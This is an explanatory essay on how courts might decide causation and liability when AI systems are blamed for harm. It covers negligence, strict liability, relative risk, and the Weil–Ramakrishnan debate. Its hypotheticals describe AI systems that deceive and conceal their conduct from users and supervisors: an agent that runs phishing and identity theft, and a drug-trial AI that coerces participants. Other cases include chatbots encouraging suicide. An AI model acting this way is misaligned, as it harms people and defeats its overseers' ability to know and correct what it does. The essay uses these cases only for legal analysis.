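# How courts might decide causation when advanced AI systems are blamed for harm

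## What an injured person has to prove

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which an injured person can sue for damages. Courts apply tort law to car crashes, botched operations and dangerous drugs, and in the last few years they have begun to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly in suits over chatbots. In each AI case, the court has to decide causation, which means whether the AI system, or something its developer did wrong, caused the injury. This is fairly easy when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, but harder when a person falls ill after months of conversation with a chatbot, because such illnesses have many causes and scientists disagree about what chatbots contribute to them.

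Lawyers also disagree about what courts should do with such cases. Some think the threat of a suit makes developers take more care. Others think verdicts on disputed science are too erratic for developers to learn from, and some would remove the causal question from ordinary trials. The answer matters a great deal in the United States. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that US regulators do little to control how companies build and release their most capable models, so general tort law is the main control on them for now.

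### The parts of a claim

Negligence, which is carelessness that injures someone, is the most important tort here. The plaintiff, the person who sues, has to prove that the defendant owed a duty to take care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, that the breach caused an injury, and that the injury is of a kind that courts compensate. English law has much the same elements. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes statements on English law and new technology, sees no conceptual reason why these elements cannot apply to AI.

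Duty is rarely an obstacle when the injury is physical, but it is much narrower for lost money or emotional distress. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, imagines a developer that carelessly releases a model, which then talks to a child in a highly sexual way and causes severe distress. He argues that the developer would owe the child no duty under existing doctrine. He wants courts to widen the duty in cases like this, where a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would.

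Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove breach. The defendant pays for the harm that its activity or product causes, however careful the defendant was. Product liability is the best-known example, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* lists what the plaintiff must show: that the defendant sold the product and was a commercial seller of such products, that the product was defective when sold, that the plaintiff was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. In practice, strict product liability often differs little from negligence. One common test for a defective design weighs the design's risks against its usefulness, which, as Ramakrishnan observes, is close to asking whether the designer was careless.

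Product liability may not cover AI at all. A federal judge in Florida has treated a chatbot as a product, but when Ramakrishnan wrote, no state court had clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Even if software counts as a product, product liability does not cover a model that a company runs only for its own purposes, because the company has not sold or distributed it.

An injured person has to prove causation in every type of claim, but what must have caused the harm differs. In negligence it is the careless act, in product liability the defect, and under a general rule of strict liability the activity itself. Wagner (2024) argues in *Causal AI* that causation matters more when fault is not required, because little else then connects the defendant to the harm.

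### What counts as a cause

Lawyers use the word "cause" in several senses, and a hypothetical case helps distinguish them. A student talks to a companion chatbot every night for a year, follows its dieting advice and develops an eating disorder.

A plaintiff has to prove both general and specific causation. General causation is whether a product or exposure can cause a given kind of injury at all, such as whether talking about dieting with a chatbot can bring on an eating disorder. Specific causation is whether it caused this plaintiff's injury, such as whether the chatbot or something else brought on the student's disorder.

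The usual legal test is whether something was a but-for cause of the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it. The chatbot is a but-for cause if the student would have stayed well had she never installed it. The test gives the wrong result when two causes were each enough to produce the injury. In the standard example, two separately set fires reach a house together, and either would have burned it down. Neither fire is a but-for cause, but it would be absurd to let both fire-setters escape liability. Similarly, if the student had used two chatbots and advice from either was enough to make her ill, each developer could argue that she would have become ill without its chatbot.

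Some states, including California, therefore ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, defines this as something that, in a reasonable person's view, helped bring about the harm. A remote or trivial contribution is not enough, but the conduct need not be the only cause. The chatbot's advice could be a substantial factor in the student's illness even if her classmates' teasing also played a part. This test usually gives the same answer as the but-for test. The word "substantial" is slightly misleading, since California courts have held that even a very minor force counts if it did cause harm. Under the council's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because another person or event was also a substantial factor.

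Proximate cause limits liability. Every injury has countless but-for causes, and courts exclude those where the harm is too far removed from the risk that made the conduct wrongful. If a bus hit the student on her way to a clinic, the chatbot might be a but-for cause of her broken leg, but hardly a proximate one. Proximate cause depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable, which is difficult to judge for AI because developers often cannot predict what a model will do.

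Lior, in *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines*, thinks that whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how generally a court frames the question. Even if nobody foresaw the exact way a model would pursue a goal its developers never gave it, the developers know that models do such things, and Lior considers that enough to make the harm foreseeable. Abungu (2026) notes that foreseeability also comes up under duty and breach, and would relax the requirement in the plaintiff's favour where the developer's design choices made the model harder to predict.

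Outsiders most often miss breach causation, the requirement that the defendant's carelessness, and not merely its product, caused the injury. Suppose the student proves that the developer skipped a safety test on dieting advice. She still has to show that the test would have led the developer to hold the model back or add a safeguard, and that she would then have stayed well. Ramakrishnan gives a similar example and uses the scholars' term for this requirement, tortious-aspect causation.

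A similar issue arises in product cases. In *Soule v. GM* (California, 1994), the plaintiff blamed a car defect for two broken ankles, and General Motors replied that the crash was violent enough to have broken them anyway. The state's supreme court held that the trial judge should have given the jury a separate instruction on that theory. It is hard to prove what would have happened otherwise, and courts sometimes ease the burden with presumptions.

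### From a population to one person

The plaintiff must prove causation, like the other elements of the claim, by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely than not, or above 50%. The plaintiff loses at exactly 50%. In California, a judge must direct a verdict for the defendant if the probabilities are at best evenly balanced. Scientists usually want stronger evidence before they call something a cause, so a court may properly find causation when scientists would still want another study.

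Many cases need no statistics. If a warehouse robot crushes a worker's hand, the timing and mechanism are enough to show what caused the injury. For illnesses with many possible causes, plaintiffs usually turn to epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. But epidemiologists compare groups, and their studies do not show why a particular person fell ill. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence that federal judges consult, explain how courts have used such studies to decide what caused one person's illness. A new edition of the manual came out in 2025, and its epidemiology chapter keeps a lot of the old text, according to Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*, a post on a blog critical of the chapter's authors.

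The bridge is relative risk (RR), the rate of an injury among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people. Suppose that each year 10 in every 100,000 teenagers who do not use a certain chatbot develop a disorder, and 30 in every 100,000 who do use it. The relative risk is 3. Of the 30 cases among users, 10 would have occurred anyway and the chatbot added 20. Pick one of the 30 at random, and the chance that the chatbot was the cause is 20 in 30. In general:

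probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

| Relative risk | Cases per 100,000 users | Cases the chatbot added | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 67% |

A relative risk of 2 means a 50% probability that the exposure caused the person's harm, so some American courts let a jury find specific causation from studies alone only when the figure is above 2. Others treat 2 as a starting point and accept a lower figure if there is further evidence. British judges have not settled the matter either. According to *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* (Laleng and Feeny, 2021), the UK Supreme Court's judges expressed different views of a "doubles-the-risk" test in *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, though the outcome did not depend on it.

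If ten million teenagers used a chatbot with a relative risk of 1.2, the low end of the table, it would cause 200 of the 1,200 cases each year, and all 1,200 plaintiffs would lose on the statistics alone. At a relative risk of 3, the high end, there would be 3,000 cases and all 3,000 plaintiffs could win, including the 1,000 who would have fallen ill anyway. The substantial-factor test would not change the result at 1.2, because it lowers how much the chatbot must have contributed but not how sure the jury must be that it contributed at all.

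The formula also rests on assumptions that often fail in real cases. One is that the relative risk measures a true effect. Green and colleagues describe a hypothetical study in which drinkers get emphysema at twice the rate of non-drinkers. The difference disappears when the sample is split by smoking: about 8% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have emphysema, whether or not they drink. Drinkers have a higher rate only because more of them smoke. The formula would put the probability that drinking caused a drinker's emphysema at 50%, even though drinking caused none of the cases. Depressed teenagers may likewise use chatbots more than others do, and a study that ignored this would wrongly attribute their existing depression to chatbots.

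Chance can also mislead. A study may report a relative risk of 1.5 with a 95% confidence interval (the range consistent with random error) of 0.8 to 3.4. The formula gives 71% for the top of that range, while the bottom would mean that the exposure protects people. A study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one.

The plaintiff must also resemble the people in the study, and an average can conceal large differences in risk. Green and colleagues quote an example in which a relative risk of 1.5 is the average of a fivefold risk for a tenth of the population and a risk of only 1.1 for everybody else. The average gives every sick person a 33% probability of causation, but the right figure would be 80% in the vulnerable tenth and 9% in the rest.

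The formula also assumes that the exposure creates new cases and does not merely hasten cases that would have come later. If it does hasten them, the relative risk understates the chance that the exposure played a part. A second assumption is that the exposure does not interact with other causes, and the formula fails when it does. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about ten and asbestos by about five, but together they multiply it by 50 or 60, so neither figure alone is useful for a smoker who worked with asbestos. A chatbot that harmed mainly people who were already unwell would raise the same difficulty.

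Evidence about the individual can change the probability that the exposure caused the disease. Suppose that genes account for half the background cases, and that tests rule them out for this plaintiff. At a relative risk of 1.5, 5 of every 15 cases would come from genes, 5 from other background causes and 5 from the exposure. Without the genetic cases, the exposure accounts for 5 of the remaining 10, so any relative risk above 1.5 takes the plaintiff past 50%. Doctors who testify often reason the same way without the arithmetic, ruling out known causes one by one. Courts call this method differential diagnosis, and it works only if other evidence has already shown that the exposure can cause the disease.

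Some statisticians object to using figures about a group to give a probability for one member. If 60% of the balls in a box are blue, they will not say that a ball taken from it and hidden behind a screen is 60% likely to be blue, because the ball either is blue or isn't. Courts still apply group figures to individuals because they have to decide about one person.

### When an association is a cause

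Before anyone can use the formula, an expert has to judge that the association in the studies is causal. Most experts work from a list that Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965, which expanded on criteria the US Surgeon General had used for smoking and lung cancer the year before. In Green and colleagues' version, the expert considers whether the exposure came before the disease, how strong the association is, whether more exposure brings more disease, whether other researchers have replicated the result, and whether a causal link is biologically plausible. The expert also considers alternative explanations, what happens when exposure stops, whether the exposure is associated with one disease or many, and how the finding fits with other knowledge. For a chatbot, the dose might be hours of use, and exposure might stop when a user deletes the app.

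Of Hill's points for judging whether an association is causal, only the order in time is indispensable. Smoking lacks specificity because it is associated with many diseases, as tobacco companies emphasized, but cigarette smoke contains many harmful agents. The strength of the association was important evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Smokers get the disease at about ten times the rate of non-smokers, and it is very hard to think of a hidden factor that could produce so large a gap. Relative risks nearer 1 leave much more room for doubt. Hill said that none of his points could prove or disprove a cause, and there is no rule for scoring them, so two honest experts can review the same studies and reach opposite conclusions.

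### Who decides

In an American tort trial, the judge decides questions of law, such as whether a duty exists, and the jury ordinarily decides whether the defendant was careless, whether that caused the injury and how much to award. But the judge can end the case if no reasonable person could find causation on the evidence. A federal judge can also exclude an expert whose method is unreliable under the Daubert standard. An appeal court hears no witnesses. It corrects legal mistakes, as in *Soule*, but otherwise largely defers to the jury's findings and the judge's rulings on experts.

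Jurors often return a general verdict, finding for one side without reporting separate findings on breach and causation. Ramakrishnan thinks this helps plaintiffs with a strong case that the defendant was careless, who can expect some leeway on causation. It also means that outsiders, including other developers, may be unable to tell what the jury concluded about the scientific evidence.

When causation is beyond common experience, the plaintiff needs an expert, and each side normally finds and pays its own. A lawyer who consults five specialists can call only the one whose opinion helps. The jury may then see one expert on each side even when most of the field agrees. Green and colleagues note that in ordinary science, a panel usually makes the judgment that a single witness makes in a lawsuit.

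Most suits settle before reaching a jury, for an amount that depends on what the parties think a jury would do. If both sides give the plaintiff a 30% chance of winning $10 million, the claim is worth about $3 million. If a trial would cost each side $500,000, the plaintiff does better to accept any offer above $2.5 million, and the defendant does better to pay anything below $3.5 million. If the judge excludes the plaintiff's only expert on general causation, the claim becomes almost worthless, as does every similar claim before that judge that depends on the same science. A plaintiff's win in a bellwether trial, an early trial of one case from a large group, raises the settlement value of the others.

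Ramakrishnan observes that heavier burdens of proof also lower what plaintiffs can get in a settlement and may deter some from suing. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle the Florida case and four related ones. The judge in Florida had refused to dismiss the suit, but no jury had heard evidence about causation.

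## The case that lawsuits make AI developers more careful

The argument that lawsuits make AI safer is that they give developers a financial reason to prevent injuries. Suppose a chatbot will injure ten people a year, doing $1 million of harm to each, and a $3 million filter would prevent five of the injuries. A developer that never pays for injuries has no financial reason to buy the filter, but one that pays for all of them would save $5 million by spending $3 million. It would not spend another $3 million to prevent one more injury, and most economists would agree with that decision because the money would do more good elsewhere. A developer that pays for the harm it causes will therefore buy every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no regulator has to work out which precautions those are.

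Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and say a company internalises that cost when it has to bear it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, applies this idea to AI liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), which compares AI with climate change. Governments can tax carbon because the damage from each ton is fairly well understood, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, it is hard to say in advance how much risk one decision at a laboratory adds, but victims can often trace an injury to a particular system. Weil would therefore make developers pay after the harm occurs.

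This depends on victims proving causation, and other supporters of tort law are less sure that they can. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out that a woman who loses her bank login to a thief may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. They would use tort law mainly to support regulation.

Liability matters most for bystanders because, unlike customers, they can't respond to an injury by taking their business elsewhere, as Weil (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Liability*. He also thinks liability can work while experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Officials need some agreement on the size of a risk before they write a rule against it, whereas a court acts after an injury and can look at what happened.

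### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil thinks negligence law would make developers pay for only part of the harm, because courts ask narrow questions about care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he imagines running someone over with his SUV. The court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to others. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether the developer followed standard safety practices but not whether it should have released a model it did not understand. A developer could then follow every standard practice, injure people and pay nothing, and would have little reason to look for better ones.

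Breach causation adds to the difficulty. Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals strangers' identities and hides all this from the user. The strangers may be able to prove the theft, but they must also prove that some extra test or safeguard would have stopped it. The model is so opaque that they may be unable to show how it would have behaved if the developer had taken more care. Weil concludes that developers should be strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove this.

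American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, meaning uncommon ones that remain very risky even when everyone takes care, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat the creation of powerful and poorly understood AI systems the same way. Courts may decline, because judges are quite hesitant to add to the list of such activities, according to van der Merwe and colleagues.

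Two legislative proposals would change the liability rules without waiting for judges to do so. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, covers cases where a model does something that would be a tort if a human did it. The developer would be liable if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could have foreseen it. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) contains a model bill that covers only disasters, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, caused by the most powerful general-purpose models. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, calls proof of negligence or defect "an impossible burden" because a few companies hold the evidence. Under both proposals, victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not breach or breach causation.

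### Damages for near misses

Even strict liability does little to deter harms too large for a company to pay for. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Weil put the upper limit of current insurance policies at around $10 billion. A company whose model killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid the damages, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a model does modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

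He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial. It deceives and coerces people into taking part and conceals this from its supervisors, and 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. Compensation totals $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million.

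That award covers the whole risk only if a deployment like this one almost always leads to such a lawsuit. If one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be $20 billion to cover the full risk. Weil acknowledges that his scheme needs near misses to be common. He estimates that punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable one if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only up to ten times if there are ten. With an insurance limit of $10 billion, those limits would be $10 trillion and $100 billion.

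Existing law is also an obstacle to the proposal in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Courts require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they dislike awards that are a high multiple of the compensation. In the drug trial, the multiple is 200. Basing the award on a disaster that did not happen also has no precedent, as the paper concedes, and it considers legislatures more likely than courts to make the change.

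### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan wants developers to face liability too, but he would keep negligence as the main rule. He objects that developers do not receive all the benefits of their models, so making them pay all the costs would lead them to withhold useful things. For example, if a developer had to pay whenever someone harmed himself using a model's answer about safe doses of a common medicine, it would train the model to refuse far too often. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if giving the answer was unjustified. Weil would use subsidies to reward AI's wider benefits, but Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with just as much reason to block the answer about doses.

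He also thinks scholars exaggerate the problem of opacity. Courts judge human error without explaining how the brain produced it. A court can examine how a company trained and supervised an employee who hurt someone, or, if a car caused the injury, the manufacturer's policies and that model's accident record. Judges and juries can use the same kinds of evidence about an AI developer.

This is a good answer on breach, but it does not settle breach causation, because evidence of poor testing does not show what better testing would have changed. On causation, Ramakrishnan relies on the courts' practice of relaxing the proof required when the breach is clear. He suspects strict liability could even hurt some plaintiffs. Suppose a child with an existing mental illness dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot, and the evidence on causation is weak. Strong evidence that the developer was careless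 may now persuade a judge to let the jury decide. Under strict liability, carelessness would no longer matter, so judges might dismiss more of these cases, though Ramakrishnan calls this speculative.

Ramakrishnan would also make breach easier to prove. Under an existing doctrine called res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", a jury can infer carelessness from the accident. If a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, the patient does not have to show exactly how it happened. He proposes a similar malfunction doctrine for AI. If a chatbot encouraged a user to kill himself, or agreed with a psychotic user that his mother was plotting against him, the jury could find the developer careless without further evidence. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

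Courts would need a way to recognise a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests asking whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or whether it violated a clear expectation of safety. Courts could also ask whether the behaviour went against the developer's intentions for the model.

The doctrine would help plaintiffs who cannot find an expert. Much of the relevant expertise is inside the AI companies, and many outside specialists used to work there and may still own shares. Independent testing groups depend on the same companies for access to models. But the doctrine applies only to breach, so the family of a user who died would still have to show that the chatbot contributed to his death.

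### Where Weil and Ramakrishnan part

For a chatbot that encourages suicide, the two proposals work similarly in practice, since the family could win under either without identifying a particular careless act. They differ more over models whose behaviour nobody knows how to predict or control. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil writes that for such models "negligence doctrine has no purchase", because there is no reasonable precaution the developer failed to take. He does not think a court would count withholding the model as a reasonable precaution.

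Ramakrishnan thinks a jury could find that a developer was careless to release a model with a large remaining risk. He compares this to *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He has found no case in which a developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and he thinks that defence would invite punitive damages. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions.

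If releasing a model can be the careless act, breach causation becomes much easier to prove, because the plaintiff could not have used a model that was never released. But *Lance* involved a drug that allegedly nobody should take. A plaintiff would find it harder to persuade a jury that a developer should have withheld a model that millions of people find useful.

This draws on an older argument about activity levels, meaning how much of a risky thing people do rather than how carefully they do it. A truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier puts more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury call him negligent if he drove well. Under strict liability, he would take the long route only if it was worth more to him than the extra risk to others. Weil thinks negligence has the same gap for AI. Ramakrishnan replies that courts leave the driver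 alone because society accepts ordinary driving, but that it has not accepted the release of dangerous AI systems.

Ramakrishnan's stronger argument concerns insolvency. He imagines a developer that has less than $1 trillion in assets and can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage. The other carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion but earns more if nothing goes wrong. In the table, the developer's assets are worth $800 billion, and a jury applying negligence would clear the developer half the time after the safer release and never after the riskier one.

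| | Safer release | Riskier release |
|---|---|---|
| Damage if disaster strikes | $1 trillion | $5 trillion |
| Expected harm to others | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Developer's expected loss under strict liability | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Developer's expected loss under negligence | $4 billion | $8 billion |

Under strict liability, either disaster takes everything the developer has, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it will give up as much as $4 billion in profit to make the safer release, because that halves its expected loss. Ramakrishnan adds that the company's lawyers could then argue for safety measures as protection against bankruptcy.

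The advantage is small. The riskier release adds $40 billion of expected harm, but the developer would give up at most $8 billion to make the safer one, even if juries always cleared it for doing so. If juries could not tell the two releases apart, the developer would give up nothing.

Weil agrees that ordinary damages fail at this scale. Besides punitive damages for near misses, he would require developers to carry more insurance for more dangerous models. A developer would then pay for the risk from the day it deployed a model. If no insurer would cover the model, the developer could deploy it only if its investors put up the money. Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule is enough for such disasters, and that regulators or independent experts must check developers' precautions beforehand. Weil would still rely mainly on liability and use regulation to fill the gaps.

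### Lawsuits as a source of information

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, thinks lawsuits can help regulators learn what to check. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she argues that courts should treat AI as a product because it can do harm on a large scale. Like Weil, she expects the threat of damages to make companies test more and add safeguards. She also prefers to examine defects in the product itself, because outsiders often have difficulty seeing AI developers' practices.

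Her model is the regulation of medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews clinical trials before it approves a drug, but some side effects appear only after a much larger and more varied group of people has taken it. The threat of suits over design and missing warnings gives the manufacturer a reason to keep monitoring the drug. The manufacturer reports what it learns to the FDA, which can then impose new requirements. The US Supreme Court has similarly observed that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that state tort suits uncover unknown hazards.

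The United States has no equivalent of the FDA for AI. Sharkey therefore sees product liability as a transitional strategy, which would push developers to take care now and give future regulators the information to write good rules. She expects the best system to eventually combine liability and regulation. The information may come slowly because, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, years or even decades can pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment. Ramakrishnan also worries that the fear of suits discourages developers from looking for evidence of harm.

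### What courts have to get right

These proposals work only if developers expect to pay more when their models do more harm. Weil said on AXRP that juries could still be quite inaccurate, so long as their awards roughly tracked the risk and were not consistently too high or too low. If half of all juries award $5 million for a $10 million injury and the other half award $15 million, a developer still expects to pay $10 million on average.

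Weil was discussing the size of awards, and mistakes about causation are harder to dismiss. If juries blame a chatbot for illnesses it did not cause, making the chatbot safer will not stop those claims. The problem is especially serious under strict liability, because the plaintiff does not have to prove that the developer did anything wrong. Negligence gives a careful developer some protection if juries can recognise care, but under Ramakrishnan's relaxed proof of causation, a careless developer could have to pay for injuries that would have happened anyway. The regulators in Sharkey's account also need accurate findings, because a mistaken verdict could lead them to write rules against a hazard that does not exist.

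## The case that verdicts are too erratic to guide developers

If juries often get causation wrong, a developer can pay a lot in damages and still have little reason to make its product safer. Suppose 100 people who have fallen ill sue a chatbot company for $1 million each, and the chatbot caused 20 of the illnesses. Accurate juries would award $20 million in total, and the company could save all of it by preventing those 20 illnesses. If juries instead cannot tell the cases apart and find for one plaintiff in five at random, the company still pays $20 million on average. But if it prevents the 20 illnesses, the other 80 people still sue and an average of 16 win, so the company saves only $4 million.

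This kind of variation, which does not depend on whether the defendant's conduct caused the harm, is noise, whereas bias is error in one direction. Marchant and Bazzi (2020) predict a bias: they expect jurors to be particularly harsh on automated vehicles that use unfamiliar AI, and to award punitive damages more often and in larger amounts than in past car cases. A manufacturer can anticipate a bias and budget for it, but cannot do the same for noise.

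Critics of tort law tend to treat three complaints as one: juries misjudge science, courts reach opposite results on the same science, and companies respond to lawsuits by hiding evidence of risk instead of reducing the risk. Any one of these could be true without the others.

### Whether juries misjudge science

Peter Huber, a lawyer and engineer, popularised the phrase "junk science" in *Galileo's Revenge* (1991). He argued that lawyers could find an expert to support almost any theory, and that jurors who heard two confident witnesses could not tell whose view was accepted in the field. His examples included a wave of suits against Audi by drivers who said their cars had accelerated on their own. Federal investigators blamed most such accidents on drivers pressing the wrong pedal. Marcia Angell, then executive editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, made a similar argument about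 silicone breast implants in *Science on Trial* (1996). Juries had awarded women millions of dollars before researchers had properly studied whether implants caused their diseases.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, applied the argument to AI in 2025 in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*. He points out that under modern product liability, much depends on what "caused" means, and jurors often decide that question when experts disagree. His main example is Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper in California. In 2014 a broken hose covered Johnson in the weedkiller Roundup, and a few months later he learned that he had non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer. A San Francisco jury awarded him $289 million, which later rulings cut to about $21 million. Yet the US Environmental Protection Agency considers Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, unlikely to cause cancer. Ball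 asks readers to imagine how absurd the reverse would seem, with the agency calling glyphosate a carcinogen and a jury declaring it safe.

The example is weaker than it looks. Ball lists the World Health Organization among the bodies that consider glyphosate an unlikely carcinogen, but in 2015 the organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. The jury therefore sided with some experts against others. Also, $250 million of the award was punitive damages, which reflect the jury's view of the company's behaviour, not how sure it was that glyphosate caused the cancer.

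When a reader of Hyperdimensional defended the courts, Ball replied that judges and juries are "not very" suited to technical decisions. He called this the empirical answer but cited no studies. Neutral scientists could test the claim by reviewing the evidence from a sample of trials without knowing who won. If their conclusions about causation usually matched the verdicts, Huber and Ball would be wrong.

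Researchers have done something similar for medical malpractice by comparing verdicts with other doctors' ratings of the care. Philip Peters, a law professor, reviewed these studies in *Doctors & Juries* (2007). Doctors won 80% to 90% of trials when the evidence against them was weak, about 70% when it was borderline and 50% when it was strong. So the verdicts loosely followed the evidence, and the mistakes mostly helped defendants. But the ratings were about carelessness, and jurors may find causation harder to judge.

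### Engineering failures in automated vehicles

Juries can easily understand most car accident cases today because they involve a driver's mistake. When software drives the car, the plaintiff will usually have to blame the software's design and show that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative that would have prevented or reduced the harm. Robert Rabin, a tort scholar, expects this to be very hard. In Stanford Law School's *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets*, he says that machine learning adds to the difficulty because the software keeps changing, and the court may have to consider updates that the company could have made but didn't. He does not expect recordings from the car to make liability easier to assign. A recording may show that the car braked late, but not whether better software would have braked sooner.

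In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, Abraham and Rabin (2019) propose eventually replacing these suits with a scheme modelled on workers' compensation. They expect arguments over "esoteric, alleged engineering failures" to be needlessly contentious and costly. The cost would matter even if juries were always right. If it takes $200,000 of expert testimony to prove a $50,000 injury, nobody will sue, and the manufacturer won't pay for the harm.

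Ramakrishnan's reply about opacity also applies here, because a court can judge the manufacturer's release decision and accident rates without knowing how the software works internally. Suppose a new version of the software crashes three times per million miles, and the old version crashed once per million miles on the same roads. The jury could reasonably conclude that the company should have withdrawn the update. The relative risk is 3, so if nothing else is known about a particular crash, there is a 67% chance that the old version would have avoided it.

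This is a good answer for cars, because companies can count miles and crashes, but it is less helpful for chatbots. A developer knows how many people use its chatbot but may not know how many of them become ill, and people who confide in a chatbot may have been in worse health to begin with. Abraham and Rabin would be wrong about cars if courts came to decide robotaxi cases on crash rates and release decisions, at about the cost of an ordinary car case.

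Ramakrishnan accepts that courts make mistakes and that fear of those mistakes can suppress useful products. He thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market. For AI, he suggests judges may need to dismiss many weak negligence claims early, including for lack of causation. Early dismissal would protect developers from erratic juries, but it relies on judges to recognise which claims are weak.

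### Opposite results on the same science

Ball compares tort law to a casino, where most people with a genuine injury get nothing and a few win a fortune, an image he takes from Huber's book *Liability*. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that these "casino dynamics" serve business customers worse than a contract that guarantees compensation. He also thinks lawyers go after the richest company that might plausibly have contributed to an injury, even if someone else was more to blame. If he is right, what a company pays depends partly on its wealth and on which jury it gets, neither of which it can change by making its product safer.

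The standard of proof makes verdicts more erratic. Two juries might hear the same evidence about a chatbot and a teenager's breakdown. If one thinks there is a 48% chance that the chatbot caused it and the other thinks 52%, the first must award nothing and the second must award full damages, even though they hardly disagree. Careful juries will therefore often reach opposite verdicts when the science is uncertain, and many AI cases are likely to be close.

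However, opposite verdicts may both be right. Other juries have found for the manufacturer in Roundup cases, but those plaintiffs had different exposures and medical histories from Johnson's. Luck also matters less to a company facing thousands of claims than to a plaintiff with only one. If verdicts follow causation on average, most of the random error cancels out over enough cases, although a few enormous awards could still dominate the total.

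David Bernstein, a law professor at George Mason University and a critic of weak science in court, thinks the law has become more settled. His *Getting to Causation in Toxic Tort Cases* describes how courts across the United States, after a difficult start, reached "a broad consensus" that plaintiffs in toxic substance cases must prove both general and specific causation. Bernstein defends this requirement. But judges who agree on the rule can still disagree about whether a given expert's testimony satisfies it. The consensus also came from long experience with drugs and chemicals, and courts do not yet have that kind of experience with AI.

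Coordinated litigation is a good test of whether verdicts are erratic, because the same experts often present the same studies in case after case. The casino comparison would hold if similar plaintiffs won in one county and lost in the next, but not if the results depended on how heavily each plaintiff used the product and what else could explain the illness.

### Why a company may prefer not to know

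The complaint about hidden evidence would hold even if juries were consistent. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (not the Wagner of *Causal AI*) makes it in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). People who sue over a toxic product need research showing that it can cause their disease. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research, and if it does none, probably nobody else will, so the victims cannot prove their case. If it does the research and finds a danger, it has produced evidence for the plaintiffs, and courts do not reliably protect companies that have tested their products thoroughly. Wagner concludes that manufacturers are rational to choose ignorance, and she reports that no toxicity research existed for more than 80% of the chemicals then in commerce.

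Wagner distinguishes this preventable uncertainty from questions that scientists cannot answer. By one calculation she quotes, a laboratory would need six million rodents, half of them exposed to a chemical, to show with 95% confidence that it gives cancer to fewer than one in a million. Other experiments would be unethical, such as randomly assigning suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that agrees with everything they say. But a developer could search its own records for users whose messages became more disturbed over time, and if it chooses not to look, the uncertainty is preventable. Wagner objects that courts make the plaintiff bear both kinds of uncertainty.

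Her argument applies mainly to harms that appear slowly and have many possible causes, so it fits depression after a year of talking to a chatbot much better than it fits a robotaxi crash.

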